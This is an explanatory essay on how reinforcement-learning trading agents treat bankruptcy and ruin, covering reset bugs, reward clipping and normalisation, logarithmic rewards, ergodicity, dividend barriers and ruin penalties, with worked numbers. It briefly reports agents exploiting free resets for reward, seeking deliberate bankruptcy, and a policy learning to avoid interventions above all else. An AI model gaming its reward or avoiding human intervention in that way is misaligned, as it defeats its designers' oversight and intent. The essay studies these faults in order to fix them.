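In the example, the hidden part of the loss is 400 with probability 5%. That averages 20, which accounts for the whole gap between −15.5 and +4.5. The simulation has no creditor, so nobody bears this loss. In a real market, the broker would normally try to collect the 400 from the account's owner. If the owner couldn't pay, the broker would bear the loss, and if the broker failed too, the loss could pass to the clearing house that guarantees the trades. The figure of +4.5 is correct only for an owner who can leave the debt unpaid. A broker that knew the odds would charge 20 for the risk, which would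 bring the owner's average back to −15.5.

The remedy is to record the full −500, including the debt, as the last reward. The episode can then end at bankruptcy without hiding the loss.

### Three values for what follows a bankruptcy

The learning target at bankruptcy has a second part, the value of whatever comes next. Suppose the owner withdraws every gain, so that the account holds 100 until it goes bankrupt. At each step, the agent either makes a safe trade that earns 1 or takes the leveraged bet with its loss capped at 100. With γ = 0.99, safe trading for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The value of always betting depends on how the program treats bankruptcy:

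| Treatment of bankruptcy | Value assigned to what follows | Value of always betting |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | 0 | 75.6 |
| Truncation, with an estimate of 50 for the bankrupt account | 50 | 117 |
| Mistaken use of the fresh account's value | the same as before the bankruptcy | 450 |

If bankruptcy ends the episode, the value of betting, V, satisfies V = 4.5 + 0.99 × 0.95 × V. The agent prefers safe trading because bankruptcy would also end its future earnings, even though the cap still leaves most of the debt out of its reward.

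Under truncation, the program adds the agent's estimate of the value of an empty account. No episode continues from that state, so a table would keep its initial entry of zero, which happens to be correct here. A neural network would instead extrapolate from low balances at which the agent was still trading. In this example, betting looks better than safe trading if the estimate exceeds 29, which is less than a third of the value of a healthy account.

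Counting the fresh account's value after a bankruptcy lets the agent record the capped loss and carry on as if it had never gone bankrupt. Deliberate bankruptcy can then be the best move for an account that has already lost most of its money. If safe trading earns 1% a step and the discount factor is 0.99, an account of 10 is worth 10. Emptying it loses 10 but brings a fresh account worth 100 one step later, for a total of −10 + 0.99 × 100 = 89.

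A refill is accurate if the owner actually puts in new money each time and the reward includes all losses, including debts. The same always-bet policy is then worth −1,550, and the agent avoids it. The free refill is harmful here because it is combined with the cap on losses. It would also mislead an agent whose owner had no more money to put in.

### How a fresh account gets into the target

Training programs often run many copies of a market side by side and restart each copy when its episode ends. *Vectorized Environments*, a guide for the widely used library of learning algorithms Stable-Baselines3, warns that the observation returned at the end of an episode is actually the first observation of the next episode. The true last observation is stored in a separate field. If a trading account went bankrupt, the returned observation would therefore show its full starting capital.

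Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, describes three ways to restart an episode in Gymnasium. Same-step mode restarts at once and stores the true last observation separately. Next-step mode, the default, returns the true last observation and restarts on the following call. The third mode leaves restarting to the user. *The Value of Autoresetting* explains that a program in same-step mode can't use the observation it has just received to estimate the value at a truncation. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), a paper on legged robots, had to change its simulator's interface to obtain the state before the reset.

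In next-step mode, the call that restarts the environment looks like an ordinary step from a bankrupt account to a fresh one. Training on this step teaches the agent that a bankrupt account is worth γ times as much as a fresh one, and Towers advises users to leave it out.

If the program correctly marks bankruptcy as a termination, the target is the reward alone, so a wrong observation does not affect it. The full refill error therefore occurs only when the program both fails to treat bankruptcy as a termination and reads the fresh account's state. Bista calls the first mistake the most common one-line mistake in computing returns, and gives a short test that checks whether the target equals the reward at every terminal step. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes software for computing such targets on graphics chips, adds that the value stored after a terminated step belongs to the next episode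 and must not be used as the continuation value.

Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how easily mistakes like these escape notice. They corrupted the data passing between a simulator and a training program, including final observations and the signals showing how an episode ended. When a fault affected up to 10% of the values it could reach, checking the learning curve against a pass mark caught at most one run in ten. Comparing the simulator's records with the training program's step by step caught every fault in the data. In 12 runs with a simulated hopping robot, the only corrupted value was a final observation recorded when the robot fell. The trained networks were identical to those from clean runs, because Stable-Baselines3 uses that observation only when an episode ends at a time limit.

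Most of the faults did little damage. Of 728 faulty runs that passed both of their learning-curve checks, 723 produced policies no more than three standard deviations worse than normal. But the runs used robot tasks with frequent rewards, and Gou and Lu warn that the result may not hold for sparse rewards or long horizons. A mistake at bankruptcy affects few steps, so it is unlikely to show in a learning curve, yet those are the steps from which an agent learns to avoid ruin. Gou and Lu also list a report that SuperSuit, a published library for multi-agent environments, had a related fault in which information from the reset overwrote the final observation.

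### When recovery is real

Whether a refill is an error depends on whether the real task continues. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a one-tenth-scale racing car that continues after a crash because a separate controller backs it away from the wall. They argue that treating each crash as a termination penalizes the car with the loss of all later driving, a penalty the designer never put into the reward. Their method multiplies the value after recovery by γ to the power of the time lost. They compared it with a version that bootstrapped from the state after recovery as though recovery took a single step.

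In simulation, the version with instant recovery crashed in every test run on all three courses. Honda and colleagues attribute this to the agent losing nothing from a crash beyond the explicit penalty. Agents trained with each crash ending the episode crashed in 70% to 87% of test runs, compared with 3% to 33% for Honda and colleagues' own method. The correct recovery time explains only part of that improvement, because their method also subtracts a running average from the rewards. Without that step, it crashed in 50%, 97% and 93% of test runs on the three courses.

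The same formula covers a trading account. If τ is the number of steps before the owner can fund a new account, the value after bankruptcy is γ^τ times that of a fresh account. With an instant refill, τ = 0 and the factor is 1. If raising new capital takes 252 daily steps, the factor at γ = 0.99 is 0.08. If no new money ever comes, the factor is zero and termination is the right model, because the hidden penalty that was a mistake for the car now reflects the loss of all future trading value.

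A neural network may still underestimate that loss. Honda and colleagues artificially lengthened the recovery time in their data and retrained small networks on it. With a recovery of 640 steps, almost none of the later value should remain after discounting, but the networks' estimates retained 31% of it. When the networks were trained to treat crashes as terminations, their value estimates also changed too little just before a crash. A trading agent could likewise overvalue an account close to bankruptcy, even if every training target is correct.

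Some methods allow the refill but subtract a penalty for it. *RVI-SAC* (2024) trains agents to maximise their average reward per step, which would be zero for any agent whose episode ended for good. It therefore restarts a fallen robot as part of the same task and subtracts a reset cost, which it adjusts automatically. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that agents exploit frequent resets to earn more reward, and that a reset cost counteracts this. In the trading example with a free refill, a cost above 70 per bankruptcy makes safe trading the better choice. A cost of 400 accounts for the missing debt, but not for the earnings that an account without new money would lose.

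### When bankruptcy is the cheapest way out

Termination gives the correct target, but it can still produce an agent that seeks bankruptcy. For example, a hedging agent might receive a reward of minus the size of its hedging error, averaging −1 a step. These penalties don't take cash from the account, so it can last indefinitely. At γ = 0.99, the expected discounted return from continuing is −100. If bankruptcy gives a reward of −50 and nothing afterwards, the agent does better by going bankrupt.

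Adding 1 to every reward reverses the preference, because continuing to trade is then worth 0 and bankruptcy is worth −49. In general, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of a path that never ends, but only c to the value of one that ends on the current step. In this example, any constant above about 0.51 makes the agent keep trading.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best if the task never ends or has a fixed length, because the agent can't affect how many times it receives the constant. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) starts from this standard result but found that the shift can still disrupt training in practice. A constant of 1 raises the values by 100 at γ = 0.99, and the resulting errors can make it harder for a common training algorithm to improve the policy.

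*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, isolates the effect in an environment with three states. The agent can move between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode. If every reward is +1, it should avoid the third state, and if every reward is −1, it should enter it at once. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards long or short episodes does well on one version and badly on the other.

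The bias also appears in larger tasks. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) trained agents to copy demonstrations in small grid worlds. Agents given positive rewards stayed until the time limit and never finished the task. Those given negative rewards ended episodes sooner, but they succeeded less often than agents with balanced rewards when an episode could also end in failure. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), ending the episode at each intervention was enough to make a policy avoid interventions above all else, even with no penalty for the intervention itself.

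The usual remedies are an extra penalty at termination or a bonus for every step survived, as *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) describes. *Market-making with reinforcement-learning (SAC)* (2020) uses a termination penalty. Its trading agent receives a penalty that grows exponentially with the size of its position. If the position exceeds the limit by a certain multiple, the simulation stops and the agent receives a further penalty.

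A termination penalty that is large enough at one value of γ can be too small at a higher one. In the hedging example, a penalty of 200 prevents deliberate bankruptcy at γ = 0.99, where continuing is worth −100. At γ = 0.999 continuing is worth −1,000, so the agent does better by going bankrupt and taking the penalty. A designer who raises γ to give late losses more weight may therefore have to raise the penalty too.

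### The arithmetic of reward clipping

Clipping can shrink a recorded loss even when the account stays solvent. Suppose a trade earns 1 with probability 99% and loses 200 with probability 1%. Its true average is 0.99 − 2 = −1.01. Clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1 records the loss as −1, and the average becomes 0.99 − 0.01 = +0.98. A wider range of −10 to 10 still gives +0.89. The recorded average is negative only if the range allows losses of more than 99, nearly half the actual loss.

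Clipping causes an equal and opposite error for the buyer of the same insurance, who pays 1 with probability 99% and receives 200 with probability 1%. The buyer's true average is +1.01, but clipping to [−1, 1] changes it to −0.98. The agent would learn to sell underpriced insurance and refuse to buy it.

Clipping applies to each reward separately, so a loss of 200 that builds up by 1 a step is counted in full. Marking to market can therefore keep gradual losses from being clipped, but not sudden ones. If rewards are measured as fractions of the account, clipping them to between −1 and 1 preserves every loss up to the whole account and removes only the debt beyond it.

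Designers clip rewards because large differences in scale can make training slow or unstable, according to *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021). Scores in Atari video games, a standard test for learning agents, differ by many orders of magnitude. But the paper criticises clipping because it changes the problem and can make the best policy impossible to reach. Dividing every reward by the same positive number avoids this because it scales all returns by the same factor, so the agent's preferences stay the same, including any about bankruptcy.

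### Normalisation with a clip

Stable-Baselines3 includes a tool that scales rewards and then clips them. Its code keeps a discounted running total of the rewards and divides each reward by the running standard deviation of that total, without subtracting an average. It then clips the result to ±10 by default. *Stable Baselines3 Documentation* (2026) lists the same default for version 2.9.0. It also advises users to normalise the agent's inputs, for instance with this tool, which normalises and clips the rewards as well unless the user turns that off. Gymnasium's equivalent reward tool divides by a running standard deviation but does not clip.

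The treatments compare as follows for the trade that earns 1 or loses 200. The normalised figures apply to independent rewards, long episodes and γ = 0.99, once the running statistics have settled.

| Treatment | Ordinary gain | Rare loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −200 | −1.01 |
| Division by 200 | 0.005 | −1 | −0.005 |
| Stable-Baselines3 normalisation | 0.007 | −1.41 | −0.007 |
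| Clip to ±10 | 1 | −10 | +0.89 |
| Clip to ±1 | 1 | −1 | +0.98 |

The normalised loss is well inside ±10, so the clip has no effect. On the same assumptions, the clip affects only rewards larger than about 71 standard deviations of a single step's reward. The rare loss itself raises that standard deviation, so it has to be very rare to exceed the limit. If the loss accounts for nearly all the variation in rewards, the clip affects it only when it happens less than once in about 5,000 steps, whatever its size.

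A crash that happens once in 2,500 trading days therefore fits within the default clipping range for an agent that acts daily. For an agent that acts every minute, the same crash happens once in 975,000 steps. Its normalised size would be about −139, and clipping would keep 7% of it. If the expected claims were 20% above the premiums, the clipped rewards would include claims worth 9% of the premiums. Ordinary price noise raises the standard deviation, which makes such a severe cut less likely.

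Clipping removes more of the first crash than of later ones, because the running statistics contain little variation when the first crash occurs. The code adds each reward to the statistics before dividing by them, a precaution that Schaul and colleagues also recommend. Even so, if an agent trading daily in a single simulated market collected premiums of 1 for 2,500 steps and then lost 3,000, the normalised loss would be nearly −50, and clipping would keep about a fifth of it.

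### Clipping the learning error

Some algorithms limit the error instead of the reward. The error is the difference between the target and the agent's current estimate, so limiting it means a single surprise can change the estimate only slightly. When each error is limited to ±1, the agent's estimate v for the one-step trade that earns 1 or loses 200 settles where upward and downward corrections balance. This happens when 0.99(1 − v) = 0.01, so v is about +0.99. The true value is −1.01, so the estimate is no better than under reward clipping.

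Limiting the error and clipping the reward have different effects when the loss is predictable. If a certain state always leads to a loss of 200, an agent with limited errors lowers its estimate in small steps until it reaches −200, while the estimate of an agent with clipped rewards never falls below −1. Limiting the error therefore hides losses that the agent can't predict, which include most crashes.

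Schaul and colleagues prefer to divide the errors by a common scale, which they estimate from the rewards and returns seen so far. They don't cap the scaled errors, so a rare loss keeps its full weight relative to ordinary gains.

### The floor under a logarithmic reward

A logarithmic reward, like the one in the toy environment of *AlphaZeroBeta*, penalises ruin more heavily than a reward equal to profit. It falls towards minus infinity as the account approaches zero and is undefined at zero and below, which is why that environment has a floor.

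Without a floor, an agent that maximised its average logarithmic reward would refuse every bet with any chance of ruin. If the floor is a share f of the current account, ruin gives a finite reward of ln f, so the agent will accept some probability of ruin. It takes a bet that ruins it with probability p, and otherwise gains a share g of the account, when (1 − p) ln(1 + g) + p ln f is above zero.

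| Floor, as a share of the account | Reward at ruin | Highest chance of ruin accepted for a 10% gain | Highest chance accepted for a 1% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | −4.6 | 2.0% | 0.22% |
| One millionth | −13.8 | 0.69% | 0.072% |
| One trillionth | −27.6 | 0.34% | 0.036% |

With any of these floors, the agent would refuse the bet that gains 10 or loses 500, because a 5% chance of ruin is too high for a 10% gain. It would accept the bet only if the floor were above 16% of the account. But an insurance seller usually faces a much smaller chance of ruin at each step, so the choice of floor can decide whether the agent sells. Making the floor a million times lower, at one trillionth of the account, only halves the acceptable risk of ruin. It also makes learning noisier, because a single ruin then outweighs about 290 gains of 10%.

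Other settings can undo this protection. If the program clips the logarithmic reward to [−1, 1], the penalty for ruin is only 1 whatever the floor, and the agent accepts up to an 8.7% chance of ruin for a 10% gain. If the program refills the account during the episode and counts the refill as a rise in value, the next reward cancels the penalty. With a floor of one millionth, for example, the agent receives −13.8 and then +13.8.

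## Calculations with ruin as a permanent state

Permanent ruin costs an account everything it would have earned afterwards, while a bankruptcy followed by a free refill does not. The further ahead an agent's return counts rewards, the more of that cost the agent takes into account.

### A robot that nobody replaces

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a delivery robot. The robot earns 100 points per delivery, minus one point for each time step. The safe route takes 20 steps, so a trip is worth 80 points. The fast route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where the robot has a 1% risk per trip of being permanently wrecked. If a robot destroyed on the way earns nothing, a fast trip is worth 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points on average.

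On a single trip, the fast route is better by 9.1 points. Over N trips without discounting, the expected totals are

- fast route: 89.1 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99ᴺ⁻¹) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ᴺ)
- safe route: 80N

After 22 trips the fast route still leads, by 1,767 points to 1,760. After 23 trips the safe route leads by about one point, and the gap keeps growing because the fast route's average total can never exceed 8,910 points. An agent that has to choose one route for the whole episode therefore learns the fast route if the episode has 22 trips or fewer and the safe route if it has more.

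With endless trips and a discount factor of γ per trip, the fast route is worth 89.1/(1 − 0.99γ) and the safe one 80/(1 − γ). The two are equal at γ = 9.1/9.9, or about 0.92, which gives an effective horizon of about 12 trips. Below that value the agent chooses the fast route, even though its estimate of the risk is exact and ruin is permanent in its simulation.

Both results follow from weighing the 9.1 points that a fast trip gains against its 1% chance of losing all future points. The trip is worth taking only when the future is worth less than 910 points, so an agent that can observe how many trips remain takes the safe route until the last 11 and then switches, however long the episode is. Together, those last trips carry a 10% chance of destruction, which lowers the agent's expected score only slightly because the episode is about to end.

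If the owner replaces a destroyed robot without penalty, the agent's future rewards are never at risk, and the fast route is better at every episode length and every γ. If the agent loses points for each replacement, the safe route becomes better once the penalty exceeds 910 points.

Comparing the routes trip by trip favours the safe one, because the robot can make two fast trips in the time one safe trip takes. Over equal time, the safe route comes out ahead only after about 1,900 time steps, or 190 fast trips, and the break-even discount factor rises to about 0.9992 per time step. Similarly, a trading strategy that earns profits quickly can look better than a safer one for much longer than a trade-by-trade comparison would suggest.

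### How discounting hides a small risk

The robot's 1% chance of ruin per trip is high. Suppose instead that an account earns 1 per step and has a chance h = 0.0001 of ruin at the end of each step. The value of the policy is then 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)), compared with 1/(1 − γ) for the same earnings with no chance of ruin.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Value lost to the risk of ruin | Extra profit per step that makes the risk acceptable |
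|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9% | 10% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 91% | 1,000% |

With daily steps, this account has a 22% chance of ruin within ten years. An agent with γ = 0.99 would accept that risk for just over 1% more profit per day. Its simulation includes every loss, and its estimate of the chance of ruin may be perfect, but discounting gives almost no weight to the years of trading lost to ruin.

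The risk of ruin halves the value when the effective horizon roughly equals the average time to ruin, here 10,000 steps. If ruin happens once in 40 years on average, a designer who wants that risk to influence the agent's choices needs a horizon of decades. As with delayed claims, shorter steps make this harder. If the agent acts every minute and the daily risk stays the same, the risk of ruin lowers the value by about 0.0025% at γ = 0.99.

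The pattern makes sense if γ is read as the probability that trading continues each day. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard form of this idea, in which the stopping time is random and independent of the agent's actions. At γ = 0.99, the agent values its account as if trading had a 1% chance of stopping each day for some unrelated reason. The imagined account therefore lasts 100 days on average, and a further 0.01% daily chance of ruin hardly shortens that. About 99 of every 100 imagined accounts close for the unrelated reason before they are ruined. A real account doesn't close this way, so if it keeps trading at this risk, it will eventually be ruined.

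These figures include only the future rewards lost because of ruin. Any money the account loses at the moment of ruin is an additional loss, and γ does not reduce it if it occurs in the same step as the decision that caused it.

### A game that is good on average and bad for nearly everyone

In the robot's case, the expected total gives the right answer if the horizon is long enough. A coin game that goes back to Ole Peters shows that a long horizon is not always sufficient. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which a player starts with 100 and chooses what share F of current wealth to stake in each round. Heads adds 50% of the stake, and tails takes away 40%.

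The average gain is 5% of the stake, so average wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.05F per round and is highest if the player always stakes everything. But a player who starts with 100, stakes everything and gets one head and one tail ends with 100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 90. A typical player who always stakes everything gets about as many heads as tails, and so loses about 5% a round.

| Share staked | Growth of the average per round | Typical growth per round | Average wealth after 100 rounds | Median wealth after 100 rounds |
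|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +1.25% | +0.6% | 346 | 186 |
| 50% | +2.5% | 0 | 1,180 | 100 |
| 75% | +3.75% | −1.9% | 3,970 | 15 |
| 100% | +5% | −5.1% | 13,150 | 0.5 |

A few players with extraordinary runs of heads account for most of the average. Of those who always stake everything, 14% are ahead after 100 rounds, but only about one in 7,000 is ahead after 1,000. Rare gains make the average better than the typical result here, whereas rare losses make it worse in the insurance seller's case. An agent that maximises the average can therefore ruin nearly every account even when that average includes every loss.

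Strictly speaking, the wealth never reaches zero, since tails always leaves 60% of it. A real account would become too small to trade.

### Ergodic and non-ergodic rewards

Baumann and colleagues call rewards ergodic if the average reward at a given step across infinitely many runs equals the average over time along one infinitely long run. If the two averages differ, the rewards are non-ergodic, and the average across runs is a poor guide to what happens to any single account.

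For a player who always stakes everything, the average reward across runs is 5 in the first round and grows from there. Along a single run, the average reward per round tends to zero because the player loses practically all of the initial 100. The fast route is also non-ergodic, since the average reward on the first trip is 89.1 but the long-run average for one robot is zero.

One apparent remedy is average-reward learning, which drops the discount factor and maximises the average reward per step over an endless run. It works for the robot, because the fast route scores zero and the safe route scores 80. It is less useful if every available policy carries some constant risk of ruin, because they all then score zero, whether the risk is 1% or 0.0001%.

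The method fails in the coin game because, as Baumann and colleagues point out, it still averages over all possible runs before evaluating the long run, and that average grows fastest when the agent bets everything. Agents trained on this game with standard learning algorithms also bet too much.

The logarithm of wealth does solve the coin game. Each round multiplies wealth, so it adds a number to the logarithm, and for a fixed F that number depends only on the coin and not on how rich the player is. The additions have the same distribution in every round, so their average across runs equals their average over time. The expected addition per round is

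½ ln(1 + 0.5F) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4F) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²)

which is highest at F = 0.25. Wealth then typically grows by a factor of 1.006 a round. This stake is an instance of the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing the bet size with the fastest long-run growth.

With logarithmic rewards, 25% is the best stake for every episode length and every γ, because each round's expected reward depends only on F. With ordinary profit as the reward, the full stake is best, again for every episode length and γ. The reward therefore causes the overbetting, and neither longer episodes nor a higher discount factor can correct it.

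The case for the logarithm depends on gains and losses that scale with the account, as they do for a trader who reinvests. It does not apply to the robot, which earns fixed points per trip. The case is also weaker when one owner holds many independent accounts. A firm that spread its capital over thousands of independent players for two rounds each would earn close to the average of 10.25% and would have no reason to stake only a quarter. Trading firms can seldom spread risk this way, because accounts that hold similar positions lose money in the same crash.

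### When a catastrophe makes a risk-neutral agent cautious

An agent rewarded only for profit can still act cautiously if ruin is permanent. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studies an agent whose wealth moves up and down in whole steps. If its wealth reaches zero, it enters an absorbing state, which it can never leave. The agent maximises expected discounted reward and has no built-in risk aversion.

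In the main example, a safe action adds 1 to the agent's wealth. A risky action adds 24 with probability 65% and otherwise subtracts 30, for an average gain of 5.1. The best policy at γ = 0.95 is still to choose the safe action while a single loss of 30 could cause ruin, and to choose the risky one only after building up a buffer.

Chen compares this with prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk, in which losses count for roughly twice as much as gains of the same size. The equivalent for the agent is a ratio: how far the value of its future falls after a loss, divided by how far it rises after a win. If p is the chance of winning and r the size of the loss divided by the size of the win, the ratio approaches a fixed level as wealth grows:

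λ = (z⁻ʳ − 1)/(1 − z), where z lies between 0 and 1 and solves γ(pz + (1 − p)z⁻ʳ) = 1

The example gives λ = 2.23, partly because the loss is larger than the win, but the ratio is above 1 even when the two are equal. With equal amounts and γ = 0.95, it is 1.55 for a 55% chance of winning, 2.14 for 65% and 4.34 for 80%.

The theorem requires γ below 1 and a growing account. Both actions must make money on average, and the risky one must make more. Then λ is above 1 whenever the loss is at least as large as the win. The model assumes that the agent knows all the probabilities. In another test, a simple learning agent without that knowledge found nearly the same values after 500,000 episodes. Those episodes started at random levels of wealth and terminated at the catastrophe, so the agent had plenty of experience near ruin.

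An agent with a high ratio is not necessarily cautious. Far from zero, a win or a loss barely changes the value of the future, although the ratio between the two changes stays the same. The agent then chooses based on immediate profit and takes the risky action, like any other risk-neutral agent. Shortening the horizon increases the ratio. With equal wins and losses and a 65% chance of winning, λ rises from 1.9 at γ = 0.99 to 2.7 at γ = 0.85. But the lower γ also makes the effect of the catastrophe fade faster with distance from zero, so a short-sighted agent can have a high ratio and little reason for caution.

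Chen varied the value assigned to ruin and found that this had no effect on the ratio λ at high wealth either. A heavier penalty increases the fall after a loss and the rise after a win in the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same.

In a shrinking account, the behaviour reverses. In one example, the safe action loses 16 each time, while the risky one gains 30 with probability 40% and otherwise loses 50, an average loss of 18. Near zero the agent gambles, even with a penalty of 100,000 for the catastrophe, because ruin is certain under both actions and a win postpones it. The nearly broke agent in the bankruptcy calculations gambled because a floor hid part of its loss, but this agent gambles even though all its losses are counted. Chen found the same behaviour near ruin in all 69 shrinking cases, but none of them let the agent stop. A trader who can close all positions and hold cash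 doesn't have this reason to gamble, unless fixed costs keep draining the account.

### Optimal dividends and certain ruin

Actuaries have studied permanent ruin under discounting since 1957, when Bruno de Finetti asked how much of its surplus an insurer should pay to shareholders. The standard aim is to maximise the expected present value of all dividends paid before ruin (Miao, 2026, *When are dividend barriers optimal?*). Shareholders keep these dividends even if the insurer is later ruined, but the money no longer protects the insurer against claims.

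In many models the best policy is a barrier policy, which keeps the surplus up to a fixed level and pays out everything above it. Ruin is certain under such a policy. Strini and Thonhauser (2021), in *Time-inconsistent view on a dividend problem with penalty*, note this for the classical model, in which the surplus drifts upwards with random fluctuations. *On the optimal dividend problem for a spectrally positive Levy process* (2013) makes the same point about barriers, and *Alternative approach to the optimality of the threshold strategy* (2011) extends it to policies with several bands of surplus. *Some Optimisation Problems in Insurance with a Terminal Distribution Constraint* (2022) describes ruin as certain under the optimal policy in many settings.

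A dividend barrier makes eventual ruin certain because it keeps the reserve from growing past a fixed level. Every year there is some chance of a run of losses large enough to wipe out even a full reserve, and over unlimited time such a run will come. Without dividends, the reserve would usually grow too large for such a run to wipe out. In the classical model, an insurer that never pays dividends has probability e^(−2μx/σ²) of ever being ruined, where x is its starting surplus, μ its average yearly profit and σ its volatility.

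Even when ruin is certain, it can take a very long time to happen. The table uses the classical model with no limit on payouts. It assumes an average profit of 2 a year and a volatility of 1, as Strini and Thonhauser do in their numerical example.

| Discount rate per year | Best barrier | Average time to ruin from the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.94 | 4.7 years |
| 10% | 2.15 | about 680 years |
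| 1% | 3.34 | about 78,000 years |

An insurer that starts with 2.15 and never pays a dividend has a 0.02% chance of ever being ruined. The optimal policy at a 10% discount rate makes ruin certain, but it takes 680 years on average. The business in this example is unusually safe. If the average profit is 0.5 instead of 2, the best barrier at the same discount rate is 2.87 and the average time to ruin falls to about 28 years.

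An optimal agent may still ruin its account when ruin is permanent. Permanence makes the agent delay ruin for as long as the delay is worth its cost in present value, and the discount rate determines how long that is. An agent can therefore eventually bankrupt its account even in a correct simulation. The time to ruin under its policy is more informative than whether ruin eventually occurs, and the owner should compare that time with how long the account has to last.

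The comparison with trading is limited because dividends leave the company, while most trading rewards are changes in an account that stays at risk, and because the classical model has no sudden jumps. Miao allows for individual claims and shows that a barrier is not always optimal. For some claim sizes, premiums and discount rates, an insurer with a small surplus should pay out all of it at once, while one with a larger surplus should keep some. The proof covers claims with tails no heavier than exponential tails, so it does not apply to market crashes with heavier tails.

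Whether ruin is certain also depends on what the owners can do. If a rule caps dividends below the average profit, the reserve can keep growing and the chance of ruin falls below 100%. Owners can also put in new money. *Optimal dividend and capital injection under self-exciting claims* (Aubert, Chevalier and Ly Vath, 2026) studies this case, with each unit of new capital costing the owners more than one unit. They rescue an insolvent company only if covering the shortfall costs less than the company would then be worth, and otherwise let it go bankrupt. When one claim makes others more likely, a burst of claims lowers that worth, so the owners let the company fail over a smaller shortfall. Refilling the reserve therefore has a realistic price in this problem. Reinforcement learning found policies for it that closely matched a separate numerical solution.

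*Reinforcement Learning for Dividend Optimization in Partially Observed Regime-Switching Diffusion Model* (Gao, Lv and He, 2026) also trains an agent to pay dividends, here with a cap on the payout rate. Once a simulated company's surplus runs out, it stays at zero. If ruin has not happened by a distant time limit, the simulation stops there. The learned policies did well on new data and were largely insensitive to this cutoff. Discounting gives little weight to anything after a distant limit, so the result does not support using short ones.

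### Adding a penalty for ruin

A designer can also subtract an explicit penalty when the account fails. In the robot example, the safe route is better once the penalty plus the lost future reward exceeds 910 points. The table shows how large the penalty must be if destruction is permanent.

| γ per trip | Value of the future at stake on the safe route | Penalty needed for the safe route |
|---|---|---|
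| 0 | 0 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 830 |
| 0.9 | 720 | 190 |
| 0.99 | 7,920 | none |

A penalty can therefore make up for a short horizon. For the account with a 0.0001 chance of ruin per step, a penalty of 9,900 times the profit per step makes an agent with γ = 0.99 demand twice the profit before it accepts the risk, as an agent with γ = 0.9999 would without a penalty. The low γ still makes learning easier, but the designer has to calculate by hand the value of the future profits lost to ruin.

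Permanent ruin takes away an account's future profits. This loss is a strong deterrent for a profitable account and a weak one for an account with poor prospects. A fixed penalty for ruin deters both accounts equally, and it can include debts to a broker, which the lost profits leave out.

How large the penalty must be depends on how early ruin becomes unavoidable. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies systems without randomness in which at most a fixed number of steps, T, can pass between the point of no return and the failure. It proves that there is always a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure wherever possible and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory but can make learning harder in practice.

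The sufficient penalty they derive includes the factor 1/γᵀ, where T is the delay in steps before the penalty arrives, because the agent discounts later penalties. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 1.8 for a delay of 60 steps and 152 for 500 steps. At γ = 0.95, it is 22 for 60 steps. A penalty that is large enough for an immediate loss can therefore be far too small for an option position whose losses arrive next year.

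Markets are random, and nearly every useful position carries some risk of ruin, so the designer wants to limit the risk rather than rule it out. Massiani and colleagues argue that a penalty alone is a poor tool for this. In their example, an agent can stay put for no reward or take a reward that leads to failure. Its best policy is to fail every time if the penalty is below 10 and never to fail if it is above 10. At exactly 10, all policies are equally good. No penalty makes the agent choose to fail one time in ten, even if the designer would accept that rate. In a market, the agent can usually vary the size of its position, so its behavior may change more gradually with the penalty, but the designer still can't tell from the penalty how large the risk of ruin will be.

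Some popular algorithms complicate this further by rewarding the agent for varying its actions, which is called entropy regularisation. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that no finite penalty then reproduces the strictly safe policy exactly, because the agent always gives unsafe actions some probability, but a large enough penalty brings it as close as desired. Above a certain finite penalty, the agent's most likely action in each state is also the strictly safe policy's most likely action, so a designer can train with varied actions and then deploy only the most likely ones. Entropy regularisation also tends to steer agents away from states with few safe actions. In a grid world with a cliff, stronger regularisation made the agent take a longer route, further from the edge.

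A ruin penalty can also have no effect. Strini and Thonhauser discount the penalty and dividends at separate rates. If the penalty is discounted, a heavier one makes the insurer hold a larger reserve before paying dividends. If it is not discounted and the insurer can pay dividends at least as fast as it earns, even an enormous penalty leaves the reserve unchanged. Ruin is certain for every finite reserve level, so the insurer pays the same penalty whichever level it chooses. An insurer that could bind itself in advance might do better by permanently restricting its payouts, but Strini and Thonhauser assume that managers reconsider the policy at every moment. A designer who removes the discount to strengthen a ruin penalty could therefore make it ineffective.

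### Shortening the horizon after a warning

In practice, the agent rarely encounters a penalty at ruin, so survival-based objectives use warnings that occur more often, such as a breach of a borrowing limit. In the method of Milosevic and colleagues, each step has a continuation factor α between 0 and 1, which is 1 if the agent stays within all limits and falls with the size of any violation. The agent receives αr instead of the reward r, and discounts what follows by γα instead of γ. A violation therefore scales down both the current reward and the weight of later rewards, as though the account might have closed at that step.

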